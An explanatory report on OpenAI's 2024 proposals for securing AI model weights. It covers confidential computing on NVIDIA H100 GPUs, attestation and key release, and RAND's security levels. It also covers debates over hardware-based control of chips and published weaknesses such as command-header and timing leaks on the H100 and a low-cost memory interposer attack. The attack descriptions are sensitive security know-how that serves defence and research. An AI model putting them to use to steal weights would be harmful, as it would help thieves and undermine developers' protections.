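# OpenAI's 2024 proposals for securing AI infrastructure with trusted computing

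## OpenAI's six measures and the threat they answer

On 3 May 2024, OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a short post on how to protect model weights from theft. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. OpenAI proposed six security measures, ranging from encryption inside AI chips to guards and audits at data centres. It asked industry, researchers and government to help develop them, because it thought conventional controls needed to be supplemented with new ones.

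OpenAI described the attackers as sophisticated groups "with strategic aims" and expected their efforts to intensify as AI grew in importance. It did not name a country, but the research organisation GovAI noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that two US officials had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. They were Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the cyberspace ambassador.

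### What a thief gets with the file

Training a model combines algorithms, data and a very large amount of computing to produce the weights, which are stored in one or more files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, collected estimates of the training costs a thief would avoid: a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs perhaps half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

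A company whose model is stolen still has the original and may not notice the theft. When the company serves the model from its own computers, it can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affect a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

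The thief also does not need the whole file. RAND advised defenders to assume that a copy compressed to four bits per weight would still perform well, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to carry dangerous capabilities. But a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, so a theft that takes years is worth much less than one that takes a night.

### Which copies have to be online

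OpenAI based its case on the premise that weights have to be available online because nearly all their social value comes from using them there. It argued that this distinguishes weights from other valuable software secrets, and its footnotes give examples. A root certificate authority, whose key is ultimately used to verify the identity of websites, can keep that key offline permanently, split it among several people who must meet to reassemble it, and store it in guarded hardware. Cryptocurrency owners can similarly keep their keys offline in a "cold wallet". Some keys do have to work online, but small security chips can use them on request without revealing them. As OpenAI observed, however, such chips can perform only limited operations, and they cannot run a language model.

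The premise combines two different needs. Customers must be able to send requests to the machines that hold the weights, and researchers must be able to load weights onto research machines to train new models. Only the first need requires a route from the public internet. RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, a public API (the interface through which outside software sends requests) and installation on another organisation's premises. Of these, only the public API has to be open to requests from the public. Training, research and internal use can in principle run on a closed network, though work would be slower and less convenient, and backups need no connection most of the time.

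Weights can evidently be available to the people who need them without being on the internet, contrary to the strong form of the premise. The day before OpenAI published, Microsoft had switched on a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, in a cloud with no connection to the internet. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that about 10,000 people could in theory use it. The system still had to pass testing and accreditation, so it was early evidence, but it was answering questions and writing code for users who reached it over a special government network.

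The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that writes requirements for security against the most capable states, with contributions from security staff at AI companies. The draft places development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to one facility and open only to signed, approved code. Thiergart and colleagues also dispute the economics behind the premise. They argue that as a company approaches fully automated AI research, more of its best models' value comes from research inside the company and less from serving customers. If so, the copy most worth stealing need never be exposed to the public. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that isolation has a drawback,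 since they leave open whether training spread over distant sites could work under their limits on data transfer.

Outgoing data can be limited even for a copy of the weights that serves the public. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. Answers in ordinary language are small and compress well, while weights are huge and compress badly, so a limit can let the answers through and hold the weights back. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), OpenAI's competitor Anthropic uses limits of this kind. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it.

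A narrower version of OpenAI's premise still holds, and it is serious. A company that sells access to a model has to keep working copies of it on machines that take requests from anyone with an account. RAND made the same assumption about commercial models, and it did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. OpenAI partly conceded that its wording was too broad, since its second measure includes networks on which AI systems can "work offline" for the most sensitive workloads.

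### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Weights, OpenAI wrote, are "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". The difficulty is in the word "decrypted".

Suppose a developer rents a server from an infrastructure provider, a company that owns and runs the machines. The developer encrypts the model's weights before storing them on the provider's disks (encryption at rest) and sends them to the server over an encrypted connection (encryption in transit), so someone who steals a disk or taps the connection can't read them. But to answer a question, the server has to compute with the unencrypted weights, so it decrypts them into memory. An administrator who controls the server can then copy them, and so can a hacker with the administrator's password.

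Encryption in use, or confidential computing, is meant to close this last gap. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates so that neither the machine's operator nor its other software should be able to read or alter what is inside. The developer then needs a way to verify, from a distance, that the machine has a TEE and which program is running in it. The provider's assurance is of little use because its own staff are among the people to guard against.

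At the factory, the chip maker fixes a secret key and a small piece of code in each chip. Together these are called the root of trust because every later check depends on them and nothing more basic exists to check them against. The chip uses keys that trace back to this root to sign a report identifying the device and the software it has loaded, including a short fingerprint computed from the software. Sending that report to a distant party for checking is called remote attestation.

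Suppose a technician in the example has altered the program so that it also writes the weights to a spare disk. Changing even one line of the program changes its fingerprint. The developer compares the reported fingerprint with that of the approved program, sees that they differ, and withholds the decryption key, so the technician gets only an encrypted file. If the fingerprints had matched, the developer would have sent the key to the protected area, the only place where the machine could decrypt the weights.

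Attestation establishes only which program is running. An approved program will pass even if it has a flaw that lets someone read out the weights. RAND therefore set three conditions: the key that encrypts the weights should originate in the TEE and stay there, the approved code should be able to output only the model's answers, and the TEE should withstand physical attack. RAND said the TEEs then available for GPUs did not meet the last condition.

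### The measures and the attackers

OpenAI's first measure extends this technology to AI accelerators, the chips, such as GPUs, that perform AI calculations. Conventional processors had offered it for years, but the first GPU versions were only just reaching the market in May 2024. OpenAI hoped that eventually only the GPUs of authorised parties would be able to decrypt the weights, and that users' requests would stay encrypted from the user's device to the particular GPUs that answer them.

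OpenAI's descriptions of its measures mostly make clear which attacker each one is meant to stop, though OpenAI did not match them one by one. A "tenant" here is one customer's separate share of a provider's infrastructure.

| Measure | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI accelerators | Weights and users' data, on the way to the chip and inside it | Remote intruders who control the host or its storage; the provider's staff |
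| Network and tenant isolation | Weights on shared infrastructure, and the routes by which they could leave | Remote intruders; other tenants; the provider's staff |
| Operational and physical security for data centres | The building, its hardware and the data there | Insiders; physical attackers |
| AI-specific audits and compliance | The developer's assurance that a provider applies the right controls | Lapses by the provider, which could help any attacker |
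| AI for cyber defence | The networks around the weights, through faster detection and response | Chiefly remote intruders |
| Resilience, redundancy and research | The system as a whole when a single control fails | All of the above |

Trusted computing, isolation and physical security put obstacles in an attacker's way. An audit doesn't stop an attacker by itself, but it may reveal that an obstacle is missing. The last measure is closer to a design rule than a control. It calls for developers to assume that each defence will fail at some point, arrange the others so that the failure doesn't give an attacker access to everything, and pay people to look for ways around all of them.

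OpenAI says surprisingly little about attacks by a developer's own researchers. It listed research credentials among the things a hacker might target, yet none of the six measures limits how many of a developer's own employees can read the weights. Presumably OpenAI left that to ordinary access controls, which it wanted the new measures to complement. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

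### A call for investment

The post is a research agenda. OpenAI set no deadlines, gave no measure of progress, and did not commit to deploying any of the new hardware protections. It wrote that "success is far from given" for trusted computing on accelerators, and gave this as the reason to invest early. The clearest account of existing practice is in the section on AI for cyber defence, where OpenAI reported using its own models to analyse security records too voluminous for human analysts. It invited readers to apply to its Cybersecurity Grant Program or for a job.

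A month later, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI outlined the security architecture of its research supercomputers. In February 2025, it linked back to the May post in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* and said it was still "exploring novel controls". OpenAI made hardly any promises in the May post, so there are no broken ones to find.

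In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading AI companies had accepted voluntary but firmer commitments, which the White House coordinated and published as *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The text, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, commits the companies to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run an insider-threat detection programme, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. These commitments cover the researcher whom the 2024 measures leave out. However, they apply only to models more powerful than any released by mid-2023, which excludes GPT-4, and the word "unreleased" leaves some doubt about whether they cover a model that the public can use but whose weights have never left the company.

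RAND's study comes closest to a standard for judging the six measures. RAND announced it in its newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), on 30 May, 27 days after OpenAI's post, and had published an interim version in 2023. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. OpenAI did not place its proposals on such a scale, but much of what it asked for appears in RAND's upper levels. Confidential computing enters at SL4, and complete network isolation for every copy of the weights not in production enters at SL5. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged that it was not ready for production in mid-2024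 and that nobody could yet reach SL5.

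## How an accelerator proves its identity and receives encrypted weights

RAND's experts regarded confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, and OpenAI spelled out in its first measure what that step should achieve on an AI chip. It asked for three properties (the short names are not OpenAI's):

1. Attestation. A GPU can prove cryptographically that it is authentic and intact.
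2. Late decryption. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, so an intruder who controls the host or the storage finds only scrambled data.
3. Binding. Every GPU has a cryptographic identity of its own, so a developer can encrypt weights and users' data for one GPU or a chosen group.

OpenAI called confidential computing on GPUs "nascent" and thought that many language models would need more scale and speed than it could yet offer. However, NVIDIA had already built the first commercial version into its H100.

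NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design but keeps most of the details private. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the design by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100, reading the public parts of NVIDIA's driver, and checking the results against NVIDIA's patents. Some of their conclusions about the inside of the chip are therefore inferences.

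### A virtual machine and a GPU

A GPU relies on an ordinary processor, the CPU, to start programs, read files and send it work. Protecting only the GPU would leave the weights exposed on their way there, so NVIDIA's design requires a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run several. The CPU encrypts the memory of each confidential virtual machine with a key unique to that machine, so the server's own operating system and its hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, cannot read it. Intel sells this protection as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

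NVIDIA's driver, the software that operates the GPU, runs inside the confidential virtual machine. PCI Express, the link between CPU and GPU, lies outside both protected areas, and the design treats it as untrusted. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware (the low-level software built into devices). The attacker can read and change traffic on the link, install different firmware on the GPU, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. NVIDIA doesn't promise that the service will keep running under such an attacker, who can always switch the server off. The design also doesn't protect against someone who opens the chip's package and probes the memory inside.

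### From the fused key to a running GPU

NVIDIA burns a unique private signing key into each GPU at the factory to serve as the root of trust. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and NVIDIA says that software, firmware and the host system never have access to it. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key.

The operator can choose whether to turn on confidential mode. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk for NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes how the host turns it on by writing the choice to a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resetting the GPU. During the reset, firmware erases the GPU's memory and any old keys, sets up a firewall, and only then opens the PCI Express link. The host is untrusted, but the attestation report later shows which mode the GPU is in, so an operator who leaves the protection off cannot hide it.

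Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, the GPU contains small processors that manage and secure it. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Unchangeable code in the FSP checks that the FSP's firmware has a valid signature, and on some boards a separate security chip checks this too. The FSP then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources and takes instructions from the driver. According to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post cited by Gu and colleagues, the GSP then starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which NVIDIA designed for confidential computing.

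This is secure boot, in which each stage verifies the next before running it. To start the GSP, the driver places the GSP's firmware in ordinary memory, which the host can alter. It then sends the FSP the firmware's address, hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the firmware and verifies the copy, so later tampering with the original should have no effect. The verified firmware then loads and verifies a second piece of firmware, which runs the GSP from then on.

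SEC2 seems to do most of the work specific to confidential computing. Gu and colleagues found evidence that it sets the boundaries of the GPU's protected memory, switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces the attestation report. It also decrypts and checks incoming data, though it cannot encrypt data, and wipes memory that a program has finished using. However, Gu and colleagues interpret the 2023 talk to mean that the FSP handles confidential mode and attestation, while NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing both. They suspect that NVIDIA moved these functions between processors as its designs changed, and they think the difference does not affect security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. That reasoning is adequate for a user, but an outside auditor would still need to know which processor's firmware to inspect.

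Once the GSP's first firmware is running, the driver and the GPU must establish encryption keys over a link that an attacker can watch. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard handshake between devices. The driver opens the session from inside the confidential virtual machine, the GSP responds, and they establish a shared master secret. From it they derive separate session keys for each kind of traffic. On an H100, Gu and colleagues counted six keys for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU's memory. Each copy engine has different keys for incoming and outgoing data. A counter also changes with every message, which prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded message.

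The firewall blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings. Gu and colleagues tested this as an attacker would, with a program that tried to read every location in the 16 MB window through which a host normally reaches the registers, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the locations returned usable values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned errors, and only 1,042 locations still returned usable values. NVIDIA has not fully documented what those locations are for, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why they need to stay readable.

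### The attestation report and its reference values

The attestation report shows a remote developer which firmware a GPU is running. Secure boot does not provide this information, and an old firmware version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature.

The verifier, the program that makes the decision, first checks the GPU's identity. It collects a chain of five certificates in which each authenticates the next, from NVIDIA's root certificate down to the certificate for the key that will sign the report. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. Since a compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's instead. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

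The GPU signs the report with an attestation key separate from its fused key. It derives the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware, so the key changes if that firmware changes. The fused key signs the attestation key's certificate.

Next, the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 records, each holding a hash of some part of the GPU's state. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the parts measured include the fuses that control debugging, the firmware and its signatures, the state of the firewalls and the settings of the hardware engines. The report also lists the driver and firmware versions in use, which the verifier uses to fetch the matching reference values from NVIDIA in a signed file called a reference integrity manifest. The verifier then compares the two sets of hashes, and any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected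 state.

If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state and run programs on it. NVIDIA warns operators not to clear this state, because the driver would then fail to load and only a reset of the whole virtual machine would fix it.

### Weights on two servers

So far, the confidential virtual machine has verified its GPU. The developer, who may be working remotely, must verify both before releasing a key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure, and a small example shows who can read the weights at each step.

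The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, stores the encrypted weights on the infrastructure provider's disks, and gives the key to a key broker, a service that releases keys according to a policy. The developer also builds and signs a virtual machine image and registers the image's hash with the verifier. The policy allows the broker to release the key only to a machine that runs this image on an approved CPU and GPU in an approved state.

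The provider has two servers, A and B. Server A has not been tampered with. On server B, an intruder wants to replace the GPU firmware F with an altered version F′ that would copy protected memory to the outside. Both servers have a copy of the encrypted weights C, and both request the decryption key K.

The verifier sends each server a fresh random number N. Software in the virtual machine gathers signed evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, tied to N, and sends it back. This prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence, which contains a different number and fails verification.

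Server A's evidence contains h(F), the hash of the approved firmware, which matches the reference value. The virtual machine's image also matches. The broker confirms the requester's identity and checks that the verifier has accepted the evidence, then sends the key K to the virtual machine over a secure channel. The virtual machine decrypts the encrypted weights C into the original weights W in its own memory, which the CPU encrypts so that the host cannot read it.

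To send W across the PCI Express link, the driver encrypts it again with a session key S and places the result, E(S, W), in a "bounce buffer", which is memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all access. The GPU fetches E(S, W), decrypts it and stores W in its protected region. NVIDIA describes the same arrangement for a single B200, a later GPU.

Server B should fail before it can send any evidence. F′ has no valid NVIDIA signature, so secure boot blocks it and the GPU never starts in confidential mode. If the intruder has found a flaw that gets F′ past the signature check, but the measurement is still accurate, the report contains h(F′). This differs from h(F), so the verifier rejects the report and the broker does not release K.

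| Step | What server A holds | Who can read W through server A | What server B holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | C on disk | Only those who already have K: the developer and the key broker | C |
| Attestation | C and evidence that matches | No one new | C and evidence that fails |
| Key release | C on disk, K in the virtual machine | Also the software in the virtual machine | C |
| Decryption | W in the virtual machine's encrypted memory | The same; the host sees encrypted memory | C |
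| Transfer | E(S, W) in the bounce buffer | The same; the host can copy the buffer but lacks S | C |
| Loading | W in the GPU's protected region | The virtual machine and the programs it runs on the GPU | C |

The host on server A never has W in readable form, although it stores the file, runs the virtual machine and carries all the traffic. The procedure's security also depends heavily on the broker. Anyone who can change its policy can approve their own machine, and anyone who takes K from it can decrypt W without a GPU. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives the model provider control of the key policy, even when a customer owns the servers. In the configuration it describes, the security company Fortanix supplies both the attestation service and the key manager.

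Several services may share the verification. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for containers, the packages in which cloud operators usually run software. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which can pass the GPU evidence to a service run by NVIDIA. If the evidence passes verification, the virtual machine receives a token and exchanges it for the key.

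Attestation cannot detect a flaw in an approved image, so NVIDIA makes the model provider responsible for hardening the image, and the Fortanix configuration disables remote login. Every software update changes the image's hash. For the container version, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the new hash before the broker releases any production keys.

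Attestation is also limited by its timing. NVIDIA describes it as typically a single event at start-up, so later requests don't have to wait for it. A user can ask the GPU for a new report at any time, and some of the measurements can change while it runs. If a later report shows a problem, the developer can refuse to release the decryption key again, but can't force a machine that already has the key to delete it.

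### What OpenAI asked for and what NVIDIA built

NVIDIA's design meets OpenAI's request for attestation fairly directly. Each GPU has a unique key and signs a report about its state, which a remote party can check. However, that party must trust NVIDIA, because NVIDIA installs the fused key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues more generally that users of such systems still have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

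It is less clear whether NVIDIA's procedure meets OpenAI's request for late decryption. OpenAI wanted weights to remain encrypted "until they are staged and loaded on the GPU". Read literally, that request is not met, because the virtual machine gets the key K and decrypts the weights W in the CPU's memory before any of them reach the GPU.

The design does serve OpenAI's reason for the request, though, which was to add a defence in case someone compromised the host or the storage. A hacker who takes over server A's host finds C on the disk, encrypted memory in the virtual machine and E(S, W) in the bounce buffer. One could also generously read OpenAI's "GPU" as the whole trusted execution environment, since NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* presents the GPU as part of the confidential virtual machine's trusted execution environment. On that reading, the weights stay encrypted until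 they enter the protected area.

Under the generous reading, the area that holds readable weights also includes an operating system, a driver, an inference server and the CPU's own protection. OpenAI noted that CPU confidential computing technologies have "had their share of vulnerabilities". Gu and colleagues say that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the sensitive data before the GPU does and has full authority to configure the GPU.

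If the broker encrypted K so that only one particular GPU could recover it, and that GPU decrypted C internally, the virtual machine would never hold K and would not need to hold W. But the virtual machine would still control the GPU. An intruder inside it could use a copy engine to send W back out, and the driver has the session key to decrypt the transferred data. To prevent this, the GPU would also have to restrict which programs can run on it and what they can output.

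Even so, keeping K out of the virtual machine would make the weights harder to steal. The intruder may already have C, since it sits on an untrusted disk, and would then need only K to get W. An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, which is too small for any limit on outgoing data to catch. If only the GPU held K, the intruder would have to send out the weights themselves, which take up hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, and such limits can catch a transfer of that size. RAND's first condition for a trusted execution environment was that the key should originate inside it and stay there, but in NVIDIA's procedure K originates with the developer and arrives later.

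NVIDIA's product falls furthest short of OpenAI's request in binding the weights to specific GPUs. Every GPU has its own key and certificate, which provide the identity needed for this, but NVIDIA's procedure uses that identity to sign reports. The developer encrypts the weights with K, which is the same for every server, and the broker's policy determines whether a server can decrypt them. The policy in NVIDIA's configuration template checks the CPU's security state and the GPU's reference values to test the hardware's type and condition. The broker considers ownership separately, when it confirms the requester's identity.

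A developer could presumably add a list of approved GPUs to the policy, because the certificates distinguish individual GPUs. This would come close to OpenAI's proposal that weights be "decryptable only by GPUs belonging to authorized parties". However, the policy controls only the release of K. Once a virtual machine has K, that key can decrypt C on any computer, including a laptop.

The same gap appears with users' data. OpenAI wanted requests to stay encrypted from the user's device to the specific GPUs that serve them. In NVIDIA's procedure, the request arrives over HTTPS, the encryption that ordinary websites use, and the service in the virtual machine decrypts it. The driver then encrypts it again for the GPU. The host can't read the request at either stage, but the user's encryption ends at the virtual machine. In a later post, OpenAI put a related goal, "client-side encryption for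 your messages with ChatGPT", on its long-term roadmap. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes this post to support its forecast that OpenAI is moving toward this technology.

NVIDIA's approach therefore achieves the purpose of late decryption against an attacker outside the virtual machine, but not against one inside it. NVIDIA supplies the identities for binding and leaves the binding itself to the developer's policy. These conclusions apply to the virtual machines and containers for which NVIDIA has published the steps. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also offers a "bare-metal" option, in which an AI lab controls a whole dedicated machine, and the key may go to a different place under that option.

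### Who decides what a GPU may run

In 2024, the phrase "authorized parties" in OpenAI's plan alarmed Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI. He called the plan "highly concerning" in his video's description, and took it to mean that only "authorized" parties would be able to train and run models. According to Video Highlight's summary of the video, *OpenAI Wants to TRACK GPUs?!*, he also worried that small companies might need approval for their hardware, and that common security standards could lead to regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to keep competitors out.

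OpenAI's wording allowed for this because OpenAI never specified who would do the authorising. But the sentence is about who can decrypt a developer's weights, and doesn't mention training or anybody else's models. The owner of the weights chooses who gets K, much as the owner of a locked file chooses who gets the password.

When a GPU fails attestation, as in Server B, the broker only withholds K. If the intruder restores the proper firmware and turns confidential mode off, the GPU will run any other model without anyone's permission, including one whose weights are free to download. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe "off" as regular GPU operation, and one server can mix confidential and ordinary virtual machines. Attestation governs the release of secrets but doesn't let a developer control which other programs a GPU runs.

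NVIDIA already has some control. Its GPUs run only firmware it has signed, and in confidential mode they accept no programs until someone switches them to "ready". At present the user does this, after a check made for the user's benefit. Berman's fear would come true only if another party controlled a similar switch that applied to all work in every mode.

*What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a GPU that loads a model only if it comes with proof that it meets a safety standard. The post compares this proof to the certificates that websites obtain from outside authorities. Much of what the proposal requires is missing. The GPU would need a check that its owner could not turn off, and an authority whose certificates it accepted. It would also need a way to recognise models, because a GPU receives only arrays of numbers and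 instructions for multiplying them, and an owner could disguise a model as some other calculation. Permits would have to expire or work only once, so that owners could not reuse copies. The mechanism would also have to withstand physical attacks by someone who has the chip, and NVIDIA's present design does not aim to protect against sophisticated ones.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* sets out a more careful scheme for enforcing international agreements on AI. Its "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would automatically check that a chip's use complies with rules that several parties have agreed on and can update together. The mechanisms would be open source, so that no party had to trust another, and would resist tampering even by states. The report presents them as additions that chip makers could make to accelerators, which supports the reply to Berman that attestation alone does not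 enforce such agreements.

Attestation would, however, be a foundation for outside oversight. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how a chip can show a user what software it has run, without the user having to trust the machine's operator. MIRI, which works on the risks of advanced AI, is interested in whether a regulator could use the same information. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending attestation across a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view. Both proposals would let others verify what happens on a chip. If a rule penalised operators whose chips failed the check, verification could become a form of control, even without a switch on the GPU.

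US lawmakers have proposed other ways to control AI hardware. Transformer's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?* reported in May 2025 that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location verification on advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. Representative Bill Foster planned a similar bill that would include a way to shut chips down. A location check or a shutdown command would need functions beyond those in the sequence that releases K.

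A later version of the objection is harder to answer because it doesn't require adding a new function to the chip. *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, a newsletter article, argues that regulators or large customers might start to require attestation before they regard any AI as trustworthy. Compliant work could then run only on certified chips, and the few companies that make them would become gatekeepers. A GPU without attestation would still work, but its owner might find few customers.

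The reply about secrets doesn't help much here, since the pressure comes from the market or the law. In the fourth measure of its proposals, OpenAI expects new AI-specific "security and regulatory standards" for infrastructure, and such a standard could well require attested GPUs. NVIDIA would then have considerable power, because it could revoke a working GPU's certificate and shut that GPU out of every job whose key broker follows NVIDIA's revocation list.

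Dependence on NVIDIA becomes more serious as more work requires attestation and fewer makers can supply it. Customers can reduce this dependence a little by using another company's attestation service, as in the Fortanix configuration, or by storing NVIDIA's reference values in advance, which NVIDIA allows for networks without an outside connection. But NVIDIA still signs those values and the certificate at the top of the chain.

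## Where accelerator confidential computing can fail

NVIDIA signs firmware that outsiders cannot fully inspect, and its GPUs depend on a CPU that another company designed. In 2024, OpenAI noted the poor record of CPU protections and wrote that "we cannot expect GPU equivalents to be flawless".

Researchers have since found weaknesses in both chips, modest ones so far in the GPU and much more serious ones in the CPU. In tests by Gu and colleagues, an attacker who controlled the host could learn something about what an H100 was doing, but the tests did not expose any weights. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract an attestation key from an Intel server, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work without any protection.

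### What an H100 reveals to its host

Gu and colleagues presented their study of the H100 at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys 2026. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD processors with SEV-SNP enabled. Confidential mode on that server did not yet support multiple GPUs at once, so they gave a confidential virtual machine a single GPU.

Researchers added logging to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver and, for one channel, copied the shared memory from the hypervisor to see what would be visible to an attacker who controls the host and the PCI Express link. They found six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

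| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's instructions to the GPU's management processor, and the replies | Headers and queue positions, but not the contents |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of data | How long a transfer takes, which hints at its size |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A counter that moves when a new fault occurs |
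| Unified virtual memory | Instructions for managing CPU and GPU memory as one address space | The queue that sets up the secure channels, but not the later traffic |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase GPU memory that a program has freed | The orders, which it cannot alter, and the "finished" signals, which it can |
| CUDA | Weights, users' data and the programs that process them | Unknown, because the software is closed |

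The command path has the clearest flaw. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the header readable, along with the markers that show which command comes next. In some cases an attacker can identify the type of command from the header alone with high accuracy. Gu and colleagues concluded that an attacker could also move the markers to make the GPU process commands out of order, repeat one or skip one. The attacker still can't read the encrypted contents or create new commands.

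The timing leak is weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so someone timing the transfers could tell large from small. On the unified-memory path, an attacker could try to point the GPU to a forged list of instructions, but the GPU's secure processor, SEC2, checks each instruction's signature and should reject any forged ones.

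Scrubbing is more worrying in principle, because the driver relies on the "finished" signal to know that the GPU has erased old data. SEC2 cannot encrypt data, so it sends that signal unprotected. Gu and colleagues did not show that a false signal leaves anyone's data readable, and they did not use any of the other leaks to steal weights. They describe the combined effect as a partial loss of integrity and some chance that an attacker could infer what the GPU is computing.

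Gu and colleagues attribute the leaks largely to compatibility. NVIDIA added protection to a large body of older software written for a trusted host, and each part needs its own repair. They recommend encrypting the headers and markers as well as the contents, and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not mention a reply. Newer drivers reserve two keys for scrubbing. One is not yet used, and Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA may intend it for encrypting the orders.

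The study's largest gap is in the path that matters most for theft, the one that carries the weights. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, moves the weights, and NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the parts that do this. Gu and colleagues intercepted CUDA's calls to an encryption library and saw it obtain the session keys for the copy engines, which fits NVIDIA's account that the software encrypts weights before they cross the link. But they could not follow what happened next, and they call their own description of it "reasoned speculation". They also could not read the firmware inside the GPU. They could check the other five paths for leaks, but the evidence that the weights are protected still comes mostly from NVIDIA.

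A single H100 is also easier to secure than the machines that serve large models, which have to split a model across several GPUs. NVIDIA later added a multi-GPU mode to the H100, but it encrypts only the PCI Express traffic. The GPUs exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, the fast link between them, because NVIDIA judged that encryption would slow it too much. An attacker who could tap NVLink could read that data. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory either, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out, so it relies on its firewall and on the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip's package. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both NVLink and memory, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes NVLink encryption as part of the system tested.

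Other researchers have attacked NVIDIA GPUs through electromagnetic emissions, shared caches and weak separation between tenants of one GPU. Gu and colleagues note that these attacks typically require the attacker to share the GPU with the victim. In confidential mode, an attacker would usually have to break into the virtual machine first, and could then already access the weights.

### Reading a server's memory for under $1,000

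The confidential virtual machine holds the key and the readable weights before the GPU does, and the CPU encrypts both when it writes them to the server's memory modules. These modules plug into sockets, so an attacker who can open the server can fit an interposer, a small circuit between a module and its socket, and observe all the data that passes between them.

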